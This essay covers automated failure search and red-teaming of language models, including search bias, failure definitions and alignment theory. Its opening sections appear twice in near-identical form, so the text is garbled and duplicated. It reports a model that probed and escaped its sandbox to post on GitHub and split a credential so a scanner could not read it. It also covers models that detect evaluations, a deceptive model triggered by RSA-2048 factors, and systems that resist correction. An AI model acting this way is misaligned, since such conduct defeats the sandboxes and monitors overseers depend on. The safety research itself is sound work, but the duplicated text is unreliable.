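# Input language, search bias and failure definition as limits on automated failure search

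## What is automated failure search, and why might lost human understanding weaken it?

An automated failure search is a procedure that proposes inputs to a system, runs the system on them, and reports the runs that meet some definition of failure. Programmers have long tested ordinary software this way. AI developers now use the same method on language models (the systems behind chatbots, which take in text and produce text), because people can read only a tiny fraction of the replies a model might give to everything it might be sent. The method is cheap and can run continuously, but somebody has to build the search and have some idea of what it should look for. If AI systems come to design other AI systems, and people no longer understand how the resulting systems work, they may not know what to look for. Whether this makes a catastrophe more likely depends a good deal on exactly how a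 search can miss a failure.

Suppose a shop uses a chatbot to answer customers, but only human staff may promise refunds. A refund promise from the chatbot is then a failure. To search for such failures, a tester writes the template "I bought a [product] and [complaint]. What can you do?" and lists ten products and ten complaints. A program fills the gaps at random, sends the message, and reports the run if the reply contains the words "we will refund you".

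This small search has the three parts of every failure search. Its *input language* is the set of inputs it can produce, here a hundred messages, none of them in Portuguese and none of them a follow-up to an earlier reply. Its *search distribution* is the probability that it proposes each message, which is one in a hundred if the program chooses uniformly at random and varies between messages otherwise. Its *failure definition* is the scan for four words, which misses the reply "your money is on its way" even though any customer would read it as a promise.

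People who test AI systems call this work *red-teaming*. They try to make the system fail, to learn how it fails before somebody else does. A human red-teamer writes awkward messages by hand. In automated red-teaming a program writes them, often a second language model told what to aim for. Testers usually report the result as an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts (or of test scenarios) in which the method produces a counted failure. This rate doesn't measure how many kinds of failure the search found. A search that draws out the same false promise nine times in ten has a rate of 90 per cent, though it has found only one kind of failure.

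Scanning for a fixed phrase is a very crude way to define failure, and many testers instead use a *judge model*, an AI model that reads the run and decides, following written instructions, whether it counts as a failure. *When AI builds itself*, an account of how much of its own research the AI company Anthropic has handed over to its model Claude, describes a judge used to identify sound research decisions rather than failures. The company picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unprofitable direction. Various Claude models were shown the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which was also shown how the session had ended, then judged whether the human or the model had the better idea. It chose the suggestion of Mythos Preview, the strongest model of April 2026, 64 per cent of the time. A judge biased towards machine-made suggestions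 could produce a similar result, so the company repeated the test on 127 moments when the human's move had been a strong one. There the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 per cent of the time, which rules out a simple bias towards them but doesn't show that the judge was right in any particular case. Software testers call a failure definition a *test oracle*, and they have long called the difficulty of getting a reliable one the *oracle problem*.

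### The chance of reporting a failure

A little probability makes the three limits precise. Call a message together with its reply a *run*. Let K be the set of runs that show some kind of failure, say a promised refund, and let D be the set of runs that the failure definition marks. Write q(K and D) for the chance that a single draw from the search distribution produces a run in both sets. (If the chatbot always answers the same message in the same way, this is just the total probability of the messages concerned. If its answers vary, q has to take in that variation as well.) One draw misses with probability 1 − q(K and D). If the draws are independent, n of them all miss with that probability raised to the nth power, so

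chance of reporting a failure of kind K = 1 − (1 − q(K and D))^n

Suppose that four of the hundred messages lead the chatbot to promise a refund. In two cases it writes "we will refund you", and in the other two "your money is on its way", but the scan catches only one of these phrases. If each message is equally likely to be drawn, q(K and D) is 2/100, or 0.02. The chance of finding at least one marked failure is then 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent, in fifty draws and 95 per cent in 150. If the tester adds the missing phrase to the scan, q(K and D) doubles to 0.04 and the chance in fifty draws rises to 87 per cent. A definition that marks only part of K therefore slows the search, but the search can still succeed.

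The example could differ in three ways. The program might strongly favour other messages, so that the two that matter come up once in ten thousand draws. The chatbot might promise refunds only to people who write in Portuguese. Or it might promise them in reply to the same four messages as before, but always in the words that the scan ignores.

| Case | q(K and D) | 50 draws | 150 draws | 30,000 draws |
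|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair choice among the messages | 0.02 | 64% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| Choice that favours other messages | 0.0001 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 95% |
| Failure only in Portuguese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure only in words the scan ignores | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More draws can make up for a narrow search. As a rule of thumb, a 95 per cent chance of success takes about 3/q(K and D) draws, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. In the last two rows the base of the power is exactly 1, so the chance of success stays at zero however many messages are drawn and however cleverly they are chosen. Real searches often learn from their earlier attempts, so their draws are not independent, and the formula then needs a separate probability for each draw: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ), where each p is the chance of success on that draw given that all the earlier ones missed. Learning can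 raise a small p, but not one that the input language or the failure definition holds at zero.

(With a hundred messages a sensible tester would forget about probability and run them all. That would settle the second row at once and leave the last two as they were. Real input languages are far too large for it.)

In all of these cases, the tester gets the same empty report they would get if the chatbot had no faults.

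### Language bias and search bias

Machine learning researchers made similar distinctions in the 1990s for another kind of search, inductive logic programming. There, a program receives examples and background facts, and looks for logical rules that account for the examples. Lavrac, Dzeroski and Numao (1999), in *Inductive Logic Programming for Relational Knowledge Discovery*, divide the restrictions on such a program into a *language bias*, which determines the rules it can express, and a *search bias*, which restricts how it searches through them. They regard some bias as unavoidable because there would otherwise be too many candidate rules to consider.

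In one example from Lavrac and colleagues, a program knows who is whose mother or father, who is female, and that mothers and fathers are parents. It also has four labelled cases: Mary is Ann's daughter and Eve is Tom's, while Tom is not Ann's daughter and neither is Eve, who is her granddaughter. From this it can learn the rule that X is the daughter of Y if X is female and Y is a parent of X. If the word "parent" is removed from the language and only one rule is allowed, a rule about mothers fits Mary but misses Eve, and a rule about fathers fits Eve but misses Mary. This is an extreme case of language bias, since no single rule gets all four cases right however long the program searches. Search bias can make a program miss a good rule that the language does allow. Many of these programs are greedy, meaning that they make whatever change looks best at each step, and Lavrac and colleagues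 warn that a greedy program easily gets stuck on a mediocre rule when a better one exists. The remedies they describe, such as keeping several candidates or taking some steps at random, change the search but not the language.

The closest match to the failure definition in this scheme is neither bias but a separate item called the notion of explanation, which is the user's criterion for accepting a rule. In its strict form, the rule must cover every positive example and no negative one. Looser forms accept high accuracy, or a rule that compresses the data. A failure definition is similar in that the user supplies the test and the search can return only what passes it. But the rule-learner has labelled examples to test its rules against, whereas a failure search is meant to find runs that nobody has seen or labelled. In full logic the strict criterion is clear, but no procedure can always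 decide whether a rule meets it. Nearly all these programs therefore use an easier check on the form of the rules, which misses some genuine cases, a problem familiar to anyone who has used a judge model.

One can also treat the language and the criterion together. Torre and Rouveirol, in *Natural Ideal Operators in Inductive Logic Programming*, put all the properties a rule must have in a single list, so covering a given example and having no more than a given number of conditions are the same kind of requirement. A failure search could formally be described this way too, as a search for runs that pass every filter, but I doubt that this would be an improvement.

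 ഇ

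## What is automated failure search, and why might lost human understanding weaken it?

An automated failure search is a procedure that proposes inputs to a system, runs the system on them, and reports the runs that meet some definition of failure. Programmers have long tested ordinary software this way. AI developers now use the same method on language models (the systems behind chatbots, which take in text and produce text), because nobody can read more than a small fraction of the replies such a model might produce. The method costs little and can run continuously, but someone has to build the search and have some idea of what it should look for. If AI systems come to design other AI systems, and people no longer understand how the resulting systems work, they may not know what to look for. Whether this makes a catastrophe more likely depends a good deal on how exactly a search can miss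 a failure.

For example, a shop might use a chatbot to answer customers but allow only human staff to promise refunds, so a refund promise from the chatbot is a failure. A tester writes a template, "I bought a [product] and [complaint]. What can you do?", and supplies ten products and ten complaints. A program fills the gaps at random, sends the message to the chatbot, and scans the reply for the words "we will refund you". If it finds them, it reports the exchange.

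Like every failure search, this small one has three parts. Its *input language* is the set of inputs it can produce, here a hundred messages, none of which is in Portuguese or follows up on an earlier reply. Its *search distribution* is the probability with which it proposes each message, which is one in a hundred if the program chooses uniformly and differs between messages otherwise. Its *failure definition* is the scan for four words. The scan misses the reply "your money is on its way", which any customer would take as a promise.

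People who test AI systems call this sort of work *red-teaming*. They try to make the system fail so they can learn how it fails before somebody else does. A human red-teamer writes awkward messages by hand. In automated red-teaming, a program writes them, often a second language model told what to aim for. Testers usually report the result as an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts (or of test scenarios) in which the method produces a counted failure. This number is easy to overinterpret, because a search that draws out the same false promise nine times in ten has a rate of 90 per cent but has found only one kind of failure.

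Scanning for a fixed phrase is one of the crudest ways to define failure. Many testers instead use a *judge model*, an AI model that reads the run and follows written instructions to decide whether it counts as a failure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how much of its own research the AI company has handed over to its model Claude, gives a good example, though the judge there was looking for sound research decisions rather than failures. The company picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive direction. Various Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could also see how the session had ended, then decided whether the human or the model had the better idea. It preferred the suggestion of Mythos Preview, the company's best model on this test in April 2026, 64 per cent of the time.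 A judge biased towards AI suggestions would also produce a figure like that, so the company repeated the test on 127 moments where the human's move had been strong. There the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. This rules out a judge that simply favours AI suggestions whatever their quality, but it doesn't show that the judge was right in any particular case. Software testers call a failure definition a *test oracle*, and have long called the difficulty of getting a reliable one the oracle problem.

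### The chance of reporting a failure

A little probability makes the three limits precise. Call a message together with its reply a *run*. Let K be the set of runs that show some kind of failure, say a promised refund, and let D be the set of runs that the failure definition marks. Write q(K and D) for the chance that a single draw from the search distribution produces a run in both sets. (If the chatbot always answers the same message in the same way, this is just the total probability of the messages concerned. If its answers vary, q has to take in that variation as well.) One draw misses with probability 1 − q(K and D). If the draws are independent, n of them all miss with that probability raised to the nth power, so

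chance of reporting a failure of kind K = 1 − (1 − q(K and D))^n

Suppose that four of the hundred messages lead the chatbot to promise a refund, two with the words "we will refund you" and two with "your money is on its way". If each message is equally likely to be drawn, q(K and D) is 2/100, or 0.02. The chance of finding at least one marked failure is then 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent, in fifty draws and 95 per cent in 150. If the tester adds the missing phrase to the scan, q(K and D) doubles to 0.04 and the chance in fifty draws rises to 87 per cent. A definition that marks only part of K therefore slows the search, but the search can still find failures.

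The case could differ in three ways. The program might strongly favour other messages, so that the two that matter come up once in ten thousand draws. The chatbot might promise refunds only to people who write in Portuguese. Or it might promise them in reply to the same four messages as before, but always in the words that the scan ignores.

| Case | q(K and D) | 50 draws | 150 draws | 30,000 draws |
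|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair choice among the messages | 0.02 | 64% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| Choice that favours other messages | 0.0001 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 95% |
| Failure only in Portuguese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure only in words the scan ignores | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More draws can make up for a narrow search. As a rule of thumb, a 95 per cent chance of success takes about 3/q(K and D) draws, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. In the last two rows, the base of the power is exactly 1, so the chance of missing stays at 1 however many draws the search makes. Real searches often learn from their earlier attempts, so their draws are not independent, and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ), where each p is the chance of success on that draw given that all the earlier ones missed. Learning can raise a small p, but not one that the input language or the failure definition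 holds at zero.

(With a hundred messages a sensible tester would forget about probability and run them all. That would settle the second row at once and leave the last two as they were. Real input languages are usually far too large for it.)

The tester gets the same empty report in all of these cases, and would also get it if the chatbot were faultless.

### Language bias and search bias

Machine learning researchers made much the same distinctions in the 1990s for another kind of search. In inductive logic programming, a program uses background facts to look for logical rules that account for a set of examples. Lavrac, Dzeroski and Numao (1999), in *Inductive Logic Programming for Relational Knowledge Discovery*, divide the restrictions on such a program into a *language bias*, which determines the rules it can express, and a *search bias*, which restricts how it searches through them.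 They regard bias as necessary because it reduces the number of candidate rules.

One of their examples concerns a small family. The program knows who is whose mother or father, who is female, and that mothers and fathers are parents. It also has four labelled cases: Mary is Ann's daughter, Eve is Tom's daughter, Tom is not Ann's daughter, and Eve is not Ann's daughter (she is her granddaughter). From this it can learn the rule that X is the daughter of Y if X is female and Y is a parent of X. If the word "parent" is removed from the language and only one rule is allowed, a rule about mothers covers Mary but not Eve, a rule about fathers covers Eve but not Mary, and no rule gets all four cases right, however long the program searches. Search bias can make a program miss a good rule even when the language can express it. Many of these programs are greedy, meaning that they make whatever change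 looks best at each step, and Lavrac and colleagues warn that a greedy program easily gets stuck on a mediocre rule when a better one exists. The remedies they describe, such as keeping several candidates in play or taking some steps at random, change the search but not the language.

Neither bias corresponds to the failure definition. The closest match in their scheme is the notion of explanation, a separate item that means the user's criterion for accepting a rule. In its strict form, the rules must cover every positive example and no negative one. Looser forms accept high accuracy, or rules that compress the data. As with a failure definition, the user supplies the test and the search can return only what passes it. But the rule-learner has labelled examples to check its rules against, whereas a failure search looks for runs that nobody has seen or labelled. The strict criterion is clear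 in full first-order logic, but no procedure can always decide whether a rule meets it. Nearly all these programs therefore substitute an easier check on the form of the rules, which misses some genuine cases, a problem familiar to users of judge models.

The input language and the failure criterion can also be treated as conditions of the same kind. In *Natural Ideal Operators in Inductive Logic Programming*, Torre and Rouveirol put all the properties a rule must have in one list, including covering a given example and staying under a given length. Formally, a failure search could be described the same way, as a search for runs that pass every filter. The order of the filters matters to a tester, though, because whether a message belongs to the input language is clear before the chatbot runs, and whether the reply counts as a failure is clear only afterwards. If the tester has kept the logs,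 somebody can go back and look for failures that the definition missed, but messages outside the input language were never sent, so there are no replies to read.

### The argument from lost understanding

The argument starts from a change in who builds AI systems. No one source gives it whole. Assembled from several, it goes like this:

1. AI systems take over most of the work of designing and improving AI systems.
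2. As they do so, people understand less of how the resulting systems work and why they came out as they did.
3. People who do not understand a system do not know what to test it for.
4. An automated failure search inherits its designers' concepts, so it does not find failures that those designers could not have described.
5. Therefore some dangerous failures go unfound, by people and by searches alike.
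6. Some of those failures would be catastrophic, and nobody could undo them afterwards.
7. Therefore the loss of human understanding makes catastrophe more likely.

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, of the Swiss university EPFL, state the first two premises almost outright in a June 2026 editorial in *Science*. "AI systems are now designed and refined by AI systems through recursive cycles", they write, as quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, and they add that these cycles can outpace human understanding. They call the result operational opacity, meaning that people can still see what a system achieves but find it harder to explain how. Liu (2026), in *《科学》：AI对人类的理解已开始超越人类对AI的理解*, a Chinese news report on the editorial, reports that they also insist that monitoring what AI systems do is not enough.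 Their reason is that people must also notice how the systems reshape human aims and judgements, which is a separate concern from the limits of testing.

Most of the evidence on how far the takeover has gone comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company was merging. In one experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best expected results. The agents closed 97 per cent over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, which plays the same role as the failure definition in a search.

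People can also lose track of research because there is too much to read. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, imagines ten thousand AI researchers running in parallel, each producing about a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, or about a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading full-time get through about a hundred million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of that output. If the number of agents grows with the world's AI computing capacity, which has been doubling every seven months, they will write about a million times as much as those people can read by September 2030. The calculation assumes that the agents are almost never idle, but even a hundredth of the initial output would be a hundred times what the readers could get through. Lermen adds that people who watch a competent machine soon stop checking it.

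In *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Grace, Young and Hart (2024) make a related case about existential risk ("x-risk"), the risk of a disaster for humanity as a whole. They argue that humans have so far developed technology largely by understanding the relevant mechanisms. Developers instead made the AI systems of 2024 by repeatedly modifying random systems towards the behaviour they wanted, so they don't know what mechanisms those systems use. Such systems are more likely to have unwanted consequences, which may be catastrophic if the systems are powerful. On this account, people had little understanding of the mechanisms to lose, even when they did all the designing. But they did know which data went in, what they changed from one version to the next, and what each change was for. Premise 2 has to mean the loss of that knowledge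 as well, or the arrival of AI designers would make no difference.

Grace and colleagues raise two objections to their own argument. The first is that developing technology without understanding it may not be so rare, since drug development seems to involve much trial and error with little understanding of how the drugs work. The second is that a technology can be unusually risky without the risk to humanity being large enough to matter.

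They say only that the catastrophe (premise 6) could be very large. The claim that nobody could undo it comes from Lermen. Developers can at present go back to an earlier model, retrain, or pause. But a strongly superhuman system that had gone wrong might misrepresent its intentions, resist correction and prevent its own replacement, and it's unclear whether any of those options would then remain. Better AI also speeds up AI research, which might leave little time to learn from earlier systems unless slow experiments or scarce hardware hold it back. Anthropic describes a similar outcome as one of several possible futures, in which the occasional misalignment of today's models (behaviour at odds with what their makers intended) grows "more frequent but less understood" as models build their successors, until people lose control. Senior figures at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a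 statement warning of a "real risk" of capabilities outrunning our ability to understand or control the systems. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprints it in full. Horvitz and West, quoted in Pettersen's *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (2026), give the more restrained warning that we may come to depend on systems we can "neither adequately understand nor effectively guide", which would be bad but not yet a catastrophe.

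The argument's middle premise, that people without understanding don't know what to test for, is a reconstruction. Horvitz and West come close to it when they hold that even partial understanding helps to catch risks early, which nearly implies that people without understanding will catch fewer. The argument needs this comparison because it concludes that catastrophe becomes more likely, which follows only if people who had kept their understanding could find failures that the others miss.

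Horvitz and West also worry that models may recognise a test and produce what the evaluators expect. Lermen cites figures from tests of Mythos Preview, in which probes of the model's internal activity detected awareness of evaluation in about 29 per cent of transcripts, while the model mentioned it in about 1 per cent. Such a model could weaken a search even if the tester knew exactly what to look for, so this problem is separate from lost understanding.

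None of these sources states that automated search inherits its designers' concepts (premise 4). Lermen comes closest, observing that the properties people want in a safe system, such as not deceiving anyone, are "hard to define and score", but this concerns the failure definition, not the choice of inputs. The premise also assumes that the designers are people, or at least think like people. If AI systems build the failure searches, the searches will inherit those systems' concepts, and the argument will need a reason to think that these fall short in the same places.

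The inheritance premise contains three claims, one for each part of a search. In the refund example, the tester's ideas enter through the template, the odds of each filling, and the phrase in the scan, and each can change without the others. Suppose the tester lets a large language model write the customers' messages instead. The template is gone, and the odds now come from the model's training and the tester's instructions. But the tester still chose the scan for "we will refund you", so a chatbot that replies "your money is on its way" still passes.

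## Can the input language express every input that could cause a failure?

An input language is *representationally complete* if it can express everything the system can receive through the interface under test. A tester who drops the refund template and lets the program write any text has a complete input language, at least for a chatbot that answers one message at a time. A language model processes text as a string of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and it can process only a limited number at once. A program can therefore list every possible input, from single tokens up to strings of the maximum length, and this list includes every message that can cause a failure on its own.

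With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 strings of exactly 20 tokens, which is only about a sentence of text. A program that tried a billion of them a second would need some 3 × 10^77 years. How soon a search reaches a given string depends on its search distribution, not on whether the input language is complete. Completeness lets a search give every string a nonzero chance of being tried, for example by picking a length at random and then picking each token at random. Such a search would eventually write to the shop in Portuguese even if its designer never thought of Portuguese, though it could take an extremely long time.

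Whether an input language is complete depends on who is sending the input, and how. Software usually converts typed text into tokens in one fixed way, so typing cannot produce some token strings. Developers also reserve certain tokens to mark where a message begins or ends. A search over typed text is therefore complete for users who can only type, but not for someone who runs the model on their own computer and feeds it tokens directly. If the model also accepts photographs, the search is incomplete for ordinary users too.

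### Languages that leave inputs out

Many searches use a narrower language on purpose. People who test ordinary software use *fuzzers*, programs that generate large numbers of test inputs. Random characters make poor test inputs because most software rejects malformed input at the first step, so the rest of the code never runs. A grammar-based fuzzer builds its inputs from rules instead. For a calculator, the rules might be that an expression is a number, two expressions joined by a plus sign, or an expression in brackets. The fuzzer can generate infinitely many expressions from these rules, such as (3+4)+12. But it can't generate 3/0, because no rule includes division, and it can't leave a bracket open, because the rules always close one. If the calculator crashes on either input, this fuzzer won't find the crash.

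Driving simulators have a similar limit. A simple one might fix a scene, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, and vary five numbers: the speed of the car, the speed of the pedestrian, the distance between them, the rain and the light. With a hundred settings for each, that makes ten billion scenes, all with a pedestrian and a van. The search can't include a mattress falling off a lorry until somebody thinks of it and builds it into the simulator. The premise that a search inherits its designers' concepts is true in this case.

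Testers of language models could use the whole language as input, but their tools often cover only part of it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University examined 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests on a model directly. Some of these tools send a fixed set of prompts, which is convenient but may miss how a system behaves over several turns of conversation. Others provide only a framework in which testers write their own prompts and code, so the input language is as broad as the testers can make it. CSET describes a tool's choice of formats, data and interface as a built-in "threat model", a set of assumptions about who might cause harm and how. If a team is concerned about a different threat, the test results can falsely reassure them.

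CSET (2024), in an earlier report from the hacker conference DEF CON, found that people there mostly used "AI red-teaming" to mean testing a model by prompting it. The frameworks that automate this testing cover only some kinds of input and interaction. For example, they would miss an attacker who finds a way to send the model inputs that bypass its guardrails entirely.

### What a prompt leaves out of an agent

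An *agent* is a model running in a loop. Software passes the model's outputs to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and returns the results as new input. At each turn the model still receives a string of tokens. A tester could write out the agent's entire history, including tool results, and see what the model does next, so testing an agent might seem no different from testing a model outside a loop.

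This is correct for a single call to the model, but we are now testing the whole loop between the model and its environment. Let x₁ be the agent's first input and y₁ the model's response. The environment then returns the second input, x₂, which depends on y₁, and x₃ depends on everything before it. To write a realistic history in advance, a tester has to know what the model would have done and what the environment would have returned at every step. A million-token history is also one of about 10^4,700,000 possible strings of that length. Running the loop is a much easier way to get a realistic history, but it requires an environment.

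The difference is between describing a situation and producing it.

| Part of the agent's situation | Describing it in a prompt | Producing it |
|---|---|---|
| Live tool responses | "The database has returned an error" | Connect a database that answers the agent's own queries, sometimes with errors |
| Stored memory | A page of invented notes | Let the agent keep notes over many sessions and read them back |
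| Weeks of operation | "You have been working for three weeks" | Run the agent through three weeks' worth of steps |
| Other agents | Lines of dialogue for a colleague | Run the other agents, which react to what this one does |
| Real consequences | "The refund has gone out" | Connect an account that money can leave |

Telling a model "you have been working for three weeks" adds only seven words to its input, whereas actually doing the work would add a long record of its own decisions and mistakes and leave its original instructions far back. The last row of the table raises a different problem, because a payment isn't text. A prompt can make a model write that it has sent the money, but no money can go missing unless the test includes an account.

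Test environments for agents are therefore more like the driving simulator than the list of all strings, because they contain only what somebody chose to build. But building them mostly requires knowing where the agent will work. A team that doesn't know how a model works internally can still give it a copy of the company's file system and leave it running for a month.

### A model that kept trying

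OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. They occurred after the company gave some of its staff access to a model designed to work on its own for very long periods, and the company then paused access.

In one incident, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model was running in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to cut it off from the outside world. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one, and submitted its results on GitHub. In another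 incident, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential to access other systems' private solutions. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them only when its program ran, so that the scanner never read the whole credential.

OpenAI gives general reasons why the earlier tests missed this kind of behaviour. Evaluations designed for models that work over shorter periods may not show what a persistent model does, test conditions never match real use perfectly, and no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour. OpenAI doesn't claim that the old tests could not have expressed the triggering situations, and it reports no experiment that would separate the possible causes. The runs may have been too short, since a ten-minute test cannot show an hour-long search for a hole. Of the possible causes, only this one is clearly a limit of the input language.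 Perhaps no test contained two conflicting instructions about where to post results, but that might just be something nobody had tried. Or the tests may have produced the behaviour but judged it one action at a time, when each step can look harmless on its own, which is a problem with the failure definition.

The GitHub incident happened during an internal evaluation, so an evaluation could evidently produce the failure if the run was long enough and the sandbox had a real hole that gave access to the real internet. There is also some direct evidence that run length matters. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, which a short test is unlikely to show, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer.

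Once staff had seen the failures, they could build tests around them, and OpenAI says that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. It also replayed a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved, with a new monitor running throughout. The monitor detected considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. But a replayed run might not go wrong in the same way as the original, partly through chance and partly because OpenAI could not reproduce the environments exactly, even though it owned them and knew what had gone wrong in them. This is all OpenAI's own account, and it includes no figures for how often the failures occurred.

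### Must a triggering input exist?

If a model only answers messages, an input language that can express every possible message includes any that would trigger a failure, though there may be no such message. Theorists have asked under what conditions one must exist.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, a badly behaved one, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

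P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad part before anybody has typed anything. Safety training can make it tiny. A prompt shifts the weights, however, because the model continues the text in whatever manner best fits what it has read so far. After a prompt s, the odds in favour of the bad part are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

so a prompt that is far more typical of the bad part raises them. If each sentence typical of the bad part multiplies the odds by about e^β, the number of sentences needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Suppose that a score from −1 to +1 measures behaviour, and that the bad part's average score never rises above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. Wolf and colleagues prove that there is then a prompt of

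(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε.

In the paper's estimate for Meta's LLaMA models, log 1/α could lie between 18 and 30, and β between 5 and 20. At the low end of both ranges, the bad part has a weight of about one in 66 million, and with ε at 0.1 the formula gives a prompt of between four and five sentences. If the weight is one in ten trillion instead, the prompt is still shorter than seven sentences. Safety training that made bad behaviour a hundred thousand times rarer would therefore add a little over two sentences to the prompt.

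Wolf and colleagues also tried this on Llama 2 13B chat, a model with safety training. Nobody can extract the bad part of a real model, so they trained a second copy to behave badly and used its sentences as the prompt. The original model began to behave badly after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted. An instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

The theorem applies to ordinary text prompts, so it is directly relevant to a text search. The proof requires more than a split of the text distribution into a better and a worse part, which is always possible. The worse part must stay bad after every prompt and stay distinguishable from the better part however long the prompt gets. Language models generally give every string at least a minute probability, so a bad sentence can have some chance of appearing even when no such part exists. The theorem doesn't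 cover a model that makes an isolated slip, or one from which training has removed the tendency altogether. The proof also assumes a true score for every sentence and scores only the next sentence the model writes, so it doesn't address failures that involve an hour of patient work on a sandbox.

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, ask a broader question, whether a network can produce every possible output if it receives the right input. Mathematicians call a function with this property *surjective*. The building blocks of most modern language models take a list of numbers x, compute a correction from a normalised copy of x, and add the correction to x:

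g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

The normalisation, LN, keeps the copy within a fixed size, so the correction f(LN(x)) is bounded. If x were a single number, x plus the correction would run from very negative to very positive as x did, and because the function is continuous it would pass through every value in between. With many numbers, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which says that any continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was. For a target output y, the map that sends x to y − f(LN(x)) takes a large enough ball into itself. Its fixed point satisfies x = y − f(LN(x)), so g(x) = x + f(LN(x)) = y. Each block is therefore surjective, and so is a network made by stacking them.

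The x in this proof can be any list of numbers. A typed prompt can't supply every such list, because each token stands for one fixed list from a finite vocabulary, and Jiang and Haghtalab say their theorems don't directly apply to prompts. They also show that the result fails for text generation, in which the model takes each of its outputs as input before producing the next. Even if the initial input can be any numbers, the second output always lies within a fixed distance of the first, so some pairs of outputs can't be produced. Their demonstration on GPT-2, an early language model, uses the setting in which the theorem holds. Starting from a 37-word sentence in a 2025 newspaper article, which the model cannot have seen in training, they recovered input numbers that make its last layer decode to that sentence. Those numbers need not correspond to any words a person could type.

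The theorem applies better to robots, because their sensors output numbers. For one common design of robot controller, almost any sequence of actions can be produced by some sequence of observations. But this assumes the observations can be any numbers, and a real camera can output only some of them.

Surjectivity is also a weak property. A program that repeats its input is surjective, but that does not make it dangerous. The theorem of Wolf and colleagues is more useful for testing with text. Under this theorem, if a model has a lasting bad tendency of the kind they describe, a fairly short message will bring it out, although finding that message is a separate problem.

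### Searching descriptions and internal states

The complete language includes some inputs that nobody knows how to produce. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves well until it reads the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody has managed to factor. The factors are a few hundred digits each, so they would fit in a message. The model can recognise them by multiplying, but a search would have to find them before it could send them.

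Christiano proposes getting around this by letting the search describe an input without producing it, as in "a message that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Christiano calls such a description a *pseudo-input*. Under any scheme that uses pseudo-inputs, Christiano wants it to be reasonably easy for a model never to misbehave on any of them, and if it does misbehave on one, the search must be able to find it easily. Christiano therefore rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model could be expected to avoid misbehaving on them. Evan Hubinger develops the idea of pseudo-inputs in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019).

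Hubinger replaces this ban with a score. For a description d, the score is

P(d) × P(the model misbehaves, given d)

with both probabilities taken over the inputs that the model will meet in use. If there is one chance in a million that somebody publishes the factors and the model comes across them, and a 90 per cent chance that it then misbehaves, the score is nine in ten million. The product is the probability that the description holds and the model misbehaves, so it can never exceed the total probability of misbehaviour. It equals that total when the description covers every bad case. Far-fetched descriptions get low scores without anyone having to forbid them.

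The language of descriptions can express every possible failure, because "an input on which the model misbehaves" is now a permitted description. Hubinger acknowledges that this shifts the work to whoever estimates the probabilities, who has no input to run and must predict the model's behavior by examining how it is built. Hubinger gives this job to an amplified version of the model itself, with people helping at least in the beginning, and concludes that everything depends on transparency, because the overseer has to know more about the model than the model does. Unlike a text search, this search can't start without an understanding of the model. Hubinger's proposal is theoretical and comes with no experiments.

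*Latent adversarial training* changes the model's internal state instead. Each layer of a language model turns one list of numbers, called *activations*, into another. For an input x, the model's output is g(h(x)), where h(x) is the activations halfway through and g is the remaining layers. Ordinary adversarial training looks for a small change δ to the input that makes the model misbehave, so that the output becomes g(h(x + δ)), and then trains the model to behave well anyway. Latent adversarial training adds δ to the activations, which gives g(h(x) + δ). The forum post *Latent Adversarial Training* presents the method as related to relaxed adversarial training and gives deception as a reason to want such methods, since a model may behave well only because it recognises that it is in training. In principle, a change to the activations could put a model into the state it would be in after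 deployment, without anyone having to build the deployment.

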